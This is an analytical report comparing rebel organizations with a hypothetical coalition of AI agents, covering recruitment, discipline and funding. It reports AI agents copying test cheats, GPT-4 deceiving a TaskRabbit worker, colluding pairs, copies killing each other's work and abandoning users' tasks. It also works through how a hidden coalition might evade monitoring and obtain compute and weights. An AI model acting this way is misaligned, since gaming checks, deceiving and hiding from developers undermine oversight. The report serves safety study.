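Kalyvas and Kocher looked for evidence in the records of the Phoenix Program, through which the United States and South Vietnam tried to capture or kill members of the Vietcong's secret political organization. Officials listed suspects by name and from 1971 marked them as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified them. Unconfirmed suspects were in far more danger than confirmed ones. The program killed 20 percent of the 50,889 unconfirmed suspects and captured 32 percent, while it killed about 4.5 percent of the 8,079 confirmed suspects and 94 percent remained at large.

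The likely reason is that real agents had an organization to hide them, while innocent people were easy to find. On that assumption, Kalyvas and Kocher estimate that the program killed or captured at least 38 innocents for every real agent. Their lower estimate for deaths alone is about five innocents per agent. Another possible explanation is that officials confirmed only suspects who stayed free long enough for evidence to build up. But officials kept collecting evidence on prisoners, and they had confirmed a smaller share of the captured than of the dead, the reverse of what that explanation predicts.

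They also counted deaths in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during a year of civil war under German occupation. One side or the other killed about 4.8 percent of civilian men of military age, against about 4.3 percent of local fighters. Only 34 fighters died, so the gap is too small to show that fighting was safer, but the figures do suggest that it was not much more dangerous than remaining a civilian. The historian William McNeill, who was in Greece as an American envoy, noted that a guerrilla also lived better than an ordinary peasant and worked less hard.

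If people want protection this badly, rebels can turn some away. Primo Levi recalled that outcasts looking for a hiding place, a fire or a pair of shoes overwhelmed his small partisan band in Italy. According to Kalyvas and Kocher, many groups prefer to train a few full-time fighters and organize their other sympathizers into civilian support networks, so a small rebel army may have more willing recruits than it can use.

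Nobody currently targets AI agents that stay out of a rebellion, so they risk little by not joining. A developer's response could change that. OpenAI's shutdown in July stopped agents that had taken no part along with those that had. If agents came to care about being kept running, a blanket shutdown would give them the same reason to join that indiscriminate violence gives a villager, because staying out would not protect them. If the developer could identify and stop only the agents that took part, the others would still have a reason to stay out. There is little sign that the July agents cared much about being kept running, beyond wanting to finish their tasks.

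### Forced recruits

Rebels themselves can also make it dangerous to refuse to join. Beber and Blattman (2010), in *The Industrial Organization of Rebellion*, asked when a rebel leader does better by kidnapping recruits than by rewarding them. In their model, leaders turn to force when they can easily punish and watch recruits, when recruits have few good alternatives if they escape, and when the group is short of resources. They checked the model's assumptions against the experiences of people abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army in northern Uganda. According to Good Authority's *The Political Science of Child Soldiering in Africa*, they interviewed more than 100 former abductees and 25 commanders from the two armies, and drew a random sample of 1,162 households.

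Children made worse guerrillas than adults but were easier to indoctrinate and disorient, so the most useful captives were young adolescents. In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, a later version of the work, Beber and Blattman concluded that leaders want children only because children are easier to intimidate and misinform. Adults have better alternatives and are harder to fool, and Blattman (2010), in *The Economics of Child Soldiering*, observed that coercing them is almost never worthwhile. He also pointed out that a group like the Lord's Resistance Army risks very little by being cruel, because it has no popular support to lose.

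These findings are hard to reconcile with Weinstein's theory that poverty makes a group select its members carefully. A poor group can also kidnap recruits, and presumably will when it has nothing to offer and no reputation to protect, as the Lord's Resistance Army did some time after its early attempts to win over villagers had failed. Beber and Blattman also found a fairly strong link between coercion and the use of children in a sample of other African rebel groups, though Blattman himself warned that believing those data means overlooking their poor quality.

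An AI agent knows what it learned in training and what is in front of it, but like a disoriented captive, it often has no way to check what another agent tells it. A false message, such as the July recruiter's assurance that a volunteer had nothing to lose, could bring in agents that would have refused if they had known the facts. Unlike a captive child in the bush, though, an agent can leave by turning to something else, and the July agents had no way to stop it.

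### What replaces selection when members are copies

In Weinstein's account, poor rebel groups test recruits by making them endure hardship, because believers will put up with more than opportunists. The test works only if recruits differ in character and have something to give up. Copies of one model have the same character, to the extent that they have one, and most of what an agent could sacrifice is its remaining computing budget. A copy planted by the developer as an informer would pass any test that a sincere copy could.

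Training therefore largely determines which AI agents are open to recruitment before any recruiter appears, as it did with the July agents, most of which ran on a persistent, cooperative model. The rest depends on the agents' situation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the July agents may have been easier to influence because the messages justified what they were already doing.

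If a coalition recruits agents because of their situation, their loyalty will depend on that situation. An agent that joins because it is stuck has no reason to stay once it is no longer stuck, whereas Weinstein's committed recruits chose their group over a more comfortable life. Recruiters could avoid this problem by choosing among different models instead of among copies of one model, since some models follow rules much more reliably than others. This would require access to several models.

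### How cheating spread in Vaid's experiments

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran the largest study so far of how one agent's misconduct affects others. It included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, most of them on gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems where one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. Their instructions were to leave the tests alone, not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code that produced the test's wrong answer.

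Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, while the file was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

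Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A single example was usually enough, raising cheating from 44 to 96 percent in gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent in gpt-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But one company's models are not always more honest. Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

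Rejecting a cheat did not fully undo its influence on other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

There are two plausible explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. Or they may use it only as a method, since no honest program could pass. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Vaid also examined the internals of a small open model for signs that it represented an accepted cheat as permission. The signal was somewhat stronger with the labels than without them, but the margins of error overlap, so this adds little evidence.

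Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some of this gap may exist because certain problems were easier to cheat on, which would affect an agent and its neighbours alike.

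When the cheater recommended its approach in the team's chat, it drew no more agents into cheating than its example alone did: 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it. When an honest agent posted a warning, the number fell to 18. The warning had to come early, however, because once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Researchers at Google DeepMind saw both reactions in a swarm of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found that it could make an unsolved problem trivial by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fake proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 percent of the agents resisted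 by checking the proofs, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no power to enforce the rule against it. This result still differs greatly from July, when no agent reported the others to a human.

### Why copying a cheat is weaker than joining a cause

In Vaid's experiments, an agent that copied a cheat passed its own test. It gave up nothing, and no other agent needed its help. The cheat offered only a selective incentive, a benefit limited to those who take part. The experiments therefore don't test the collective action problem, in which a rebel must sacrifice something for a benefit that others will share.

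The habit also faded quickly, so it would not sustain a rebellion for long. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, it cheated 70 percent of the time, against 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. When the agents in the networks of 256 moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

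Agents can pass on a method through files more easily than they can pass on a motive for using it. The agents of 19 July used their predecessors' files, but they may have had their own reasons for doing so. A lasting coalition would need to pass on its purpose, perhaps through training or through instructions that every new member reads and accepts. Nobody has yet tested whether an accepted cheat passes on a purpose when it ends up in a later model's training data. Vaid calls this an important open problem.

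A few stubborn agents can change what a larger group chooses, at least when the group has no stake in which option wins. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired up agents, asked each to pick a name from a list, and rewarded the pair for choosing the same one. Whole populations settled on one name without any central direction. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. When these agents made up a large enough share of the population, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from a few percent to more than half, depending on the model and the name. In a similar experiment with people, published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues found a tipping point at about 25 percent.

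The followers in these games had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they earned more by matching. A small core of committed agents might therefore set a coalition's habits and vocabulary quite easily. Getting the others to accept losses for the core's goals is harder, and neither experiment tested it.

### People who work for AI systems

Some jobs need a human body, a legal name or a face, and an AI coalition would have to find people to do them. The simplest way is to pay them. In a 2023 test, researchers from the group that later became METR asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. With some help from the researchers, it hired a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. By early 2026, agents could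 offer people money for physical tasks on a website called RentAHuman. A Wired reporter who signed up as a worker found mostly jobs promoting AI start-ups, so the site is better evidence that such hiring has become easy than that agents acting on their own want to hire people.

Other people have worked for AI systems without pay. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, reviewed hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on the discussion site Reddit and found a recurring pattern. It typically began in April 2025, when a user of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model came to believe that a conscious being had awakened in their conversations. The user introduced this persona to others online, and within weeks was posting almost nothing but text it had written.

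The pair then usually started a project, and users ended up doing some of the work that recruiters and couriers do for a rebel group. Some spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Others kept "spores", files that described a persona well enough to revive it later, sometimes on another company's model. Many set up forums, wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. Users also copied and pasted messages between personas. In one exchange the personas switched to base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to people, and Lopez suspects that the users no longer knew what they were passing on.

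Observers disagree about how far the AI directed any of this. Lopez thinks that most of the relationships harmed the user, chiefly by reinforcing false beliefs, but leaves open whether the personas were pursuing goals or had by chance produced text that people like to repeat. Commenters on the post objected that the evidence was anecdotal, that the users took most of the initiative, and that some users may have thought they were helping fellow beings in need. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* argues for a wider definition that would cover any AI system that uses people merely as a means to its own goals, regardless of the effect on their beliefs. That definition would include the case of the TaskRabbit worker, who had no delusions about AI.

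Successful recruitment depends on whether such helpers stay, and many did not. Some left after catching the AI in an obvious lie. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, people in these communities mourned it as they would a friend or lover, but Lopez saw activity fall off and users begin to return to their old interests. Other users campaigned against the retirement and got the model restored within days. Lopez notes that future models will know that this can work. Many of the people who complained had presumably just liked the old model, but the campaign is the best example so far of humans organizing to protect an AI system from its developer.

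### Hired hands and members

A hired helper works only as long as the pay outweighs the trouble and risk. Suppose a courier values the time and trouble of an errand at 10, and an AI agent pays 12. If the police begin to ask questions and the added risk raises that value to 200, the agent has to pay more than 200 for each new errand or find another courier who hasn't heard about the police. The courier also has nothing to lose by talking to them. A few such people in the village could be fatal to a young rebel group in Uganda, and an AI coalition that relied on hired helpers would leave witnesses with no reason to protect it. The coalition could limit the damage by telling each helper as little as possible, but people who don't know whom they are working for cannot become loyal to it.

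A member is someone who stays when the danger rises. The devotees whom Lopez describes come closer to this than the TaskRabbit worker does, because they worked for months without pay and some acted when their persona was under threat. But they risked only time and embarrassment, and there is no evidence yet of how many would have continued if they had faced prison. Rebel groups keep frightened members partly by hiding them, feeding them and surrounding them with comrades. An AI system can offer company at any hour, but it would need other people's help to hide someone from the police.

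## Discipline: how leaders control members they cannot easily watch

A member who stays when the danger rises can still do the wrong thing. He may pocket money meant for weapons, kill someone whose death turns the public against the cause, or spend the week at home and report a patrol that never happened. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a leader (the principal) must rely on subordinates (the agents) whose aims differ from his and whose conduct is hard to observe. Every employer faces some version of it, but a company can send in auditors or take a thief to court, whereas a rebel group has to hide its accounts from the courts.

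### Why secret organizations keep paperwork

Leaders need receipts, reports and lists of members to control people they rarely see, but a government can capture or intercept all of these. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines this trade-off between control and security in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013). Many groups keep detailed records, even though it would be safer to write nothing down and let each cell do as it likes. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the head of al-Qaida, emailed a cell in Yemen to complain that its expense report lacked dates, and to ask why it had bought a new fax machine when it already had two. Outsiders know about the email because an American reporter, Alan Cullison, bought a looted computer in Kabul in 2001 that contained it.

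Al-Qaida in Iraq, a forerunner of Islamic State, kept even more paperwork. In 2007 American forces near the town of Sinjar captured about 700 forms on foreign recruits. The forms had fields for details such as a man's name, his alias, the money he had brought and the work he expected to do. The same cache held contracts signed by suicide bombers and departing fighters. Other captured files included payrolls. *Insurgent Compensation* (2013), by Benjamin Bahney and colleagues, analyses 3,799 payments recorded in them. These papers let leaders check that money reached the right people and that recruits kept their promises. They also gave American analysts the group's own records of its members and finances.

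Leaders take this risk because unsupervised members can do more harm to the group. The people who join such groups tend to be passionate and hard to discipline. Without supervision, as Boing Boing (2013) summarized the argument, they carry out overlapping, self-defeating attacks and spend uncontrollably. Shapiro expects leaders to want more control when members' aims differ more from their own, and when attacking the wrong people would lose the group support. Captured papers are a biased sample, though, because a group that wrote nothing down would leave nothing to capture.

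### How quickly the risk adds up

Suppose each message has a small chance, q, of exposing the group. If the messages are independent, then after M messages

chance of staying hidden = (1 − q)^M

AI agents can coordinate quickly, but sending messages so fast also shortens the time they are likely to stay hidden. Suppose q, the chance that any one message exposes the group, is 1 in 10,000. After 1,200 messages, about as many as the July agents posted in their first three hours, the group has an 89 percent chance of still being hidden. The chance falls to 50 percent at about 6,900 messages and is under 0.1 percent after 70,000, roughly the total by the end of 13 July. A human group that sent 20 messages a day would take almost a year to send 6,900, while the July agents, at their average rate, needed about twelve hours.

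Independence means that noticing one message does not change the chance of noticing the next. This was plainly false in July, when the messages sat together on a service that OpenAI ran, because anybody who was reading it could read them all. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that nobody is watching, and that otherwise q is 1 in 10,000 as before. The chance of staying hidden after 70,000 messages is then about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001, or 30 percent. Another 70,000 messages would barely change it, because nearly all of that 30 percent comes from the chance that nobody is watching.

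A watcher also has to understand what the messages mean, and OpenAI's staff at first did not. Once someone does, they can learn the organization's whole history at once from the stored messages. The July agents could not have avoided this by writing less to each other, because OpenAI's systems also recorded their actions and reasoning. A human cell can choose to keep no records, but the developer makes that choice for agents running on its machines.

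### Distance, loyalty and punishment

Leaders have less need to watch members who would obey anyway. In a simplified version of the model that the political scientist Scott Gates proposed in *Recruitment and Allegiance* (2002), a fighter obeys when

(chance of punishment × punishment) + value of loyalty > gain from disobeying

Suppose a fighter could steal money worth 20 to him, and being punished would be as bad for him as losing 50. Near headquarters he has a 60 percent chance of being punished, so his expected loss is 30 and he leaves the money alone. In a remote valley the chance is only 20 percent, so his expected loss is 10 and he takes the money. If he shares his leader's ethnicity or beliefs, he might also lose friendship and self-respect worth 12 to him by betraying the group. His expected loss in the valley is then 22, which is enough to stop him from stealing. Gates therefore treats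 ethnic and ideological distance much like geographic distance, since all of them make obedience harder to secure. Weinstein's opportunists, who have little loyalty, need the closest supervision.

Physical distance hardly matters for AI agents on one network, because a message reaches all of them in moments. But the July agents had no punishment, which is the first part of the formula, so they had reason to follow a coordinator's orders only if they felt some loyalty or expected to gain by it.

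Agents that control shared machines can punish each other, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but did not tell them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Copies disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed each other's work.

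The newest model, Mythos 5, handled this best. Its copies reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some Mythos 5 copies agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers abandoned the work their users had given them. In many of the truces, the copies also asked for a human to step in, which a coalition in hiding could not do without exposing itself.

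These copies had the same weights but fought because their assignments conflicted. Any coordinator who divides up work also gives its members different aims, so a group of identical members still has a principal-agent problem.

### Training fighters to kill and to hold back

Recruits have to learn to kill, and once they have, they may rob, rape or murder people whom their commanders want left alone. Amelia Hoover Green describes this problem in *The Commander's Dilemma* (2018). She argues that political education, meaning regular lessons on what the war is for and whom fighters may harm, can restrain recruits even when no officer is there to punish them.

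Her main case is El Salvador's civil war of 1980 to 1992. From interviews with former fighters, she concluded that the FMLN rebels put far more into political education than the army did. A United Nations truth commission later registered more than 22,000 complaints of serious violence. Complainants blamed the state's forces and their allies in about 85 percent of cases and the FMLN in about 5 percent. The gap fits her theory, but the rebels also depended on villagers for food and silence, which gave them another reason not to harm them. And political education restrains fighters only if it includes lessons in restraint. Despite their political study, the core members of the Shining Path massacred villagers who opposed them.

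In AI systems, training plays the role of political education, and the developer controls it. The developer also faces a version of the commander's dilemma. OpenAI wanted agents that would attack the program in the test and nothing else. It had also trained agents to take tasks from another agent, called an orchestrator. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that this training played an important part in making them defer to other agents. The obedience they had learned toward an approved orchestrator carried over to an agent that nobody had approved.

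A rogue coordinator gets this obedience without effort but cannot easily shape it, because it can send messages but cannot retrain anyone. It has to accept its members as restrained or reckless as they already are. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that noticed many others violating the same HOLD order it had received, and decided to keep following it.

### Coalitions inside cooperative teams

A rogue coalition would probably start inside a team that has legitimate work to do. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few members of such a team would favour themselves at the others' expense. The agents scheduled hospital patients and supplies, divided up software jobs or arranged meetings. They talked for several rounds before each made its choices. The researchers could calculate the score for any combination of choices, so they knew what each agent had given up.

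The researchers defined regret as the gap between an agent's score and the best it could have achieved given what everyone else did. If regret averages 0.30 for outsiders and 0.10 for coalition members, the coalition has an advantage of 0.20. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one. They gave the two agents ordinary instructions in one version and told them to maximize their combined reward in another.

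With ordinary instructions, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion, because 19 coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to favour itself, the advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, and 19 coin tosses produce 15 or more heads about once in a hundred tries. An AI judge that read the conversations found a clear increase in collusive talk in 2 of the 19 models with ordinary instructions and in 15 with instructions to favour the pair.

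Agents often planned to collude and then made choices that did not serve the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They suggest several possible reasons, including poor coordination and the lack of a useful move. In the hospital setting, having a well-placed member helped a coalition more than having willing ones. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

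When the two colluders claimed authority over the rest of the team, they sometimes both went for the same attractive job, which increased their own regret by a factor of up to 2.65. Telling agents to deceive and manipulate helped them less than asking them to maximize their joint reward. Two countermeasures, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records, significantly reduced collusion.

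The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the experiment cannot fully separate that benefit from the benefit of secrecy. Each game ended after one set of choices, so no player had to keep a promise over time or punish a partner for breaking one.

### How teams of agents fail

Most multi-agent teams have no conspirators, but they still make mistakes. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent that gets an ambiguous message may invent the missing details, and it may take an instruction not to do something as an instruction to do it. Small errors grow as a message passes from one agent to the next. In *PARLEY* (2026), a test in which partners had to solve puzzles together, 52 percent of 1,621 failures were in coordination, such as losing track of what the other partner had done, while only 12 percent came from misreading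 the puzzle.

A team of agents may therefore perform worse than one agent working alone. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes work by Cemri and colleagues, who ran seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and found that the teams often did little better than one agent. About 42 percent of the failures came from poor setup, such as unclear roles, and 37 percent from breakdowns between agents. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested pairs of agents on problems that a single agent could solve, and the pairs did worse than the best that one agent could do alone. The problems often began when the agents made up facts that neither had stated. A simple fix helped, which suggests that the agents were able to cooperate but did not do so by default.

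Teams of language models make more mistakes when they have to divide up the work themselves. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared teams that assigned their own tasks with teams that received assignments in advance. The teams that assigned their own tasks had a median of 19 failed software tests, against 4 for the others, and their members often overwrote each other's files without noticing.

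Another problem with copies is that they tend to have the same idea at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a computer game, 18 of them created a branch of the project with the same name. In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 out of 2.4 million. A person stuck in a queue might leave and relieve the pressure, but each of these agents responded by asking more often. In July the successor complained that the board had "too many duplicate efforts", and it issued hundreds of assignments partly to fix that.

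Putting one agent in charge does not reliably help. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 1,702 records of agent discussions in which the way the group was organized caused or worsened a failure. In 1,379 of them, a supervisor or another part of the hierarchy chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or amplified an error. When Anthropic named one agent chief executive of its game project, the games were as bad as before.

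Agents also adopt bureaucracy very easily. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents had three hours in the game Minecraft to "build a thriving civilization". One agent became the leader, apparently because it was at the top of the directory. The group wrote rules, issued permits, kept a ledger of rations and sent about 5,900 messages, but its members spent the run in crowded shelters, short of food.

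A group may also overrule the one member that knows better. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a choice. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models between 17 and 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

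Newer models are improving, though not always by cooperating. In the game project, agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

### A thousand agents and one database

The largest success so far is a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote the proof, which has 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days under one researcher's direction. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and repeated each other's work, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. The group's platform, Prove2Me, solved this with a shared map of which statements depended on which.

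*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then reproduced the proof without that platform or a researcher to steer them. One agent had instructions to lead by splitting up the problem, and the other 999 had instructions to expect work from the lead and ask when a task was unclear. All of them had access to a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. They took 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an earlier Anthropic project that used 16 agents.

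The agents had a good deal of help. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project, and automatic messages reminded the lead 19 times to keep going. A computer also checked every step of every proof, so helpers could not pass off bad work as good and the lead did not have to trust them. This nearly solved the principal-agent problem. A rebel commander has no such way to check a report of an ambush. A rogue AI coalition could check some jobs this way, since an agent can test a break-in method by trying it, but not others, such as judging whether a hired courier will talk.

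The database raises Shapiro's trade-off again. It kept 1,000 agents from losing track of each other's work by recording who was doing what, but this is the kind of file that investigators hope to capture. Anthropic used its position to monitor the agents closely. All their traffic passed through one gateway, software checked each command before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions. A coalition in hiding could keep such a record and risk losing everything at once if it were captured, or do without it and expect the lost work and duplication that made the early attempts at Fermat fail.

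### Whether human rules would work on agents

People keep order in organizations partly through reputation, since someone who cheats a colleague this year may have trouble finding help next year. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that rules based on reputation cannot simply carry over to AI agents, because operators can copy, replace or reconfigure the agents, and an agent may act under changing names. In Gates's formula, expulsion might count as a loss of 50 for a human fighter, but as almost nothing for an agent that can return a minute later under another name. Signed messages help only if the others refuse to deal with newcomers, which prevents the group from growing.

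Copies of a model are also poor at reviewing each other's plans. Five people may catch a mistake that one commander would miss, but five copies may all miss it for the same reason. Törnberg recommends drawing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. He also recommends holding identifiable people or organizations responsible for what their agents do. A rogue coalition could perhaps assemble such a mix of reviewers, but it has no legitimate operator to hold responsible.

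His proposals are for authorized institutions, such as scientific journals whose papers AI agents write and review. He presents them as hypotheses and suggests testing them by giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. Until somebody runs such tests on groups that have to stay hidden, nobody can say whether discipline would be harder or easier for AI agents than for rebels.

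Discipline could well be easier for a leader that controlled the machines its members ran on. Such a leader could stop a disobedient instance and start another from the same weights, with the same instructions but none of the history that led the first one to disobey. It could also test a copy on a harmless task before trusting it with a dangerous one. No rebel commander has been able to do this. The July coordinators couldn't either, because the machines belonged to OpenAI.

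## Resources: taxes, contraband and sponsors for rebels, money and computers for AI

An AI leader that wanted to stop, copy and replace its members at will would first need its own computers, and it would have to keep paying for them. Rebel leaders also face continuing expenses. The money from one bank robbery can buy rifles, but fighters need food every day, so a group that means to last has to use its control over people or goods to raise regular income. According to Civil War Paths' *Armed Group Funding and Adaptation*, most groups combine several sources of funding: foreign states, supporters abroad, natural resources, taxes, kidnapping and looting.

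### Bandits who stay

Mancur Olson explained in 1993 why an armed group might prefer taxing people to robbing them. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so villagers who expect such visits stop producing anything he could carry away. A stationary bandit controls one place and keeps other bandits out. He will still be there next year, so he gains by taking only part of the harvest and protecting the rest.

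Suppose a village has goods worth 100. A bandit who takes everything gets 100 once and nothing afterwards, because the villagers leave. A bandit who takes 30 a year has 90 after three years and 120 after four. If he expects an army or a rival to drive him out within three years, he does better by plundering. In Olson's theory, bandits who hold back do so out of self-interest, because they expect to stay.

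### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Eastern Congo is a good place to test this idea because the government lost control of much of it in the 1990s. Dozens of armed groups, along with units of the national army, raised their own taxes there. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018) reconstructs the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites year by year from 1995. Surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewing households and training local people to work out who had controlled the village and what they had charged.

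The region's two main minerals differ in how easily miners can hide them. A coltan miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry the ore out in bags of up to 75 kilograms. An armed group can stop the porters at a roadblock and take a share. A gold miner finds ten grams on a good day and can hide it in his clothes or swallow it.

Events far from Congo set off price booms in both minerals. In 2000, Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, and the price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for safe assets. Congolese armed groups had little or no influence on these prices, so changes in the groups' behaviour after a boom were probably responses to it.

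When coltan became more valuable, armed groups settled at the mines, mainly those near airstrips from which traders could fly the ore out. They set up customs posts there and protected the miners. When gold became more valuable, they settled in the villages where miners' families lived, on average ten hours' walk from the mine. They could not find the gold to tax it, so they sold permits to work in the mines and collected poll taxes and taxes on market sales instead. These taxes are harder to collect, and the groups built administrations and courts to support them. In villages near coltan mines, by contrast, groups dismantled their tax offices during the coltan boom because of the rise in coltan's value.

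These effects are moderate. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of taxation, control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33. The data also rely on people's memories of events up to about 20 years earlier. But Sánchez de la Sierra repeated the analysis for every possible span of years and found effects in the same direction in about 70 percent of them.

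A rebel group can run an elaborate tax system. In 2017 the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, about 16 taxpayers for each member. It took a census, issued tokens to people who had paid their monthly tax, and ran monopolies on beer, spirits and cigarettes. It set its business tax at 10 percent to compete with the government's rate.

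*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, studies a military operation in the same region that stopped rebels from taxing certain villages. The rebels responded by plundering the people they had been taxing, which supports Olson's point about time. A government that cuts off a group's steady income can therefore make the group more violent before weakening it.

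### What al-Qaida in Iraq did with its money

Rebels who control no mines can fund themselves through crime. RAND's *An economic analysis of the financial records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* (2010), by Bahney and colleagues, used captured accounts from Anbar province in 2005 and 2006, when the group was at its strongest there. Mahajan's *Financial Records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* cites the study's figure for the group's income, $4.3 million between June 2005 and May 2006. That is nearly $12,000 a day, mostly from extortion, theft and black-market sales.

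The group earned enough in Anbar to send large sums to other provinces, but its administrators kept little cash, according to SIWPS's *RAND Monograph Discussion*. It therefore depended on a continuing supply of new money. Its members were poorly paid for the risk they ran, and Bahney and colleagues concluded that most had not joined for the money. This is an exception to the theory that wealth attracts opportunists, perhaps because the leaders controlled the money tightly and passed little of it on.

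Attacks cost far more than the explosives and weapons used in them, because the group also had to pay to maintain the organization that carried them out. Attacks became more frequent as spending rose, which led the researchers to suggest that disrupting the money could slow the violence. But leaders sending more money to places where they had already planned attacks could explain part of the link.

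### Why Islamic State taxed people when it had oil

Al-Qaida in Iraq later became Islamic State, which kept its predecessor's financial practices (RAND, 2016) but handled much larger sums. In late 2014 it was exploiting more than 360 oil and gas fields in Syria and Iraq, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Will Losing Territory Cripple Islamic State*. Yet even in Deir az-Zor, the province with two-thirds of Syria's energy assets, only about a third of its revenue came from oil, and most of the rest came from taxes and confiscations, according to leaked accounts summarized in Centives' *The Economics Of ISIS Governance* (2015).

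Mara Revkin, who studies how Islamic State governed, argued in a 2020 article that the cost of war and the group's ideology explain its taxation better than greed alone. Alami (2014) estimated that the group had at least 50,000 fighters in Syria and doubted that oil and looted bank money could pay for them and for the territory they held. Islamic State also claimed to be a state under Islamic law, which requires Muslims to pay certain taxes, so collecting them was part of that claim regardless of how much money they raised. *Beyond Greed* likewise finds that no single motive explains why armed groups tax.

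Good Authority's *Can ISIS overcome the insurgency resource curse* argues that oil also made Islamic State and the civilians it ruled more dependent on each other. Rebels can dig up diamonds with shovels and sell them quickly, but an oil field needs equipment and skilled workers.

### What an AI coalition would have to obtain

Each instance of an AI agent needs electricity, cooling and hardware with enough memory to hold the model. The coalition also needs a stored copy of the weights to start new instances. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the weights of a closed model such as Claude stay on servers its developer controls unless somebody steals them. To rent hardware, the coalition would need accounts with cloud companies and a way to pay, and some companies would ask for proof of identity. It would also need repairs when disks fail or software updates break things.

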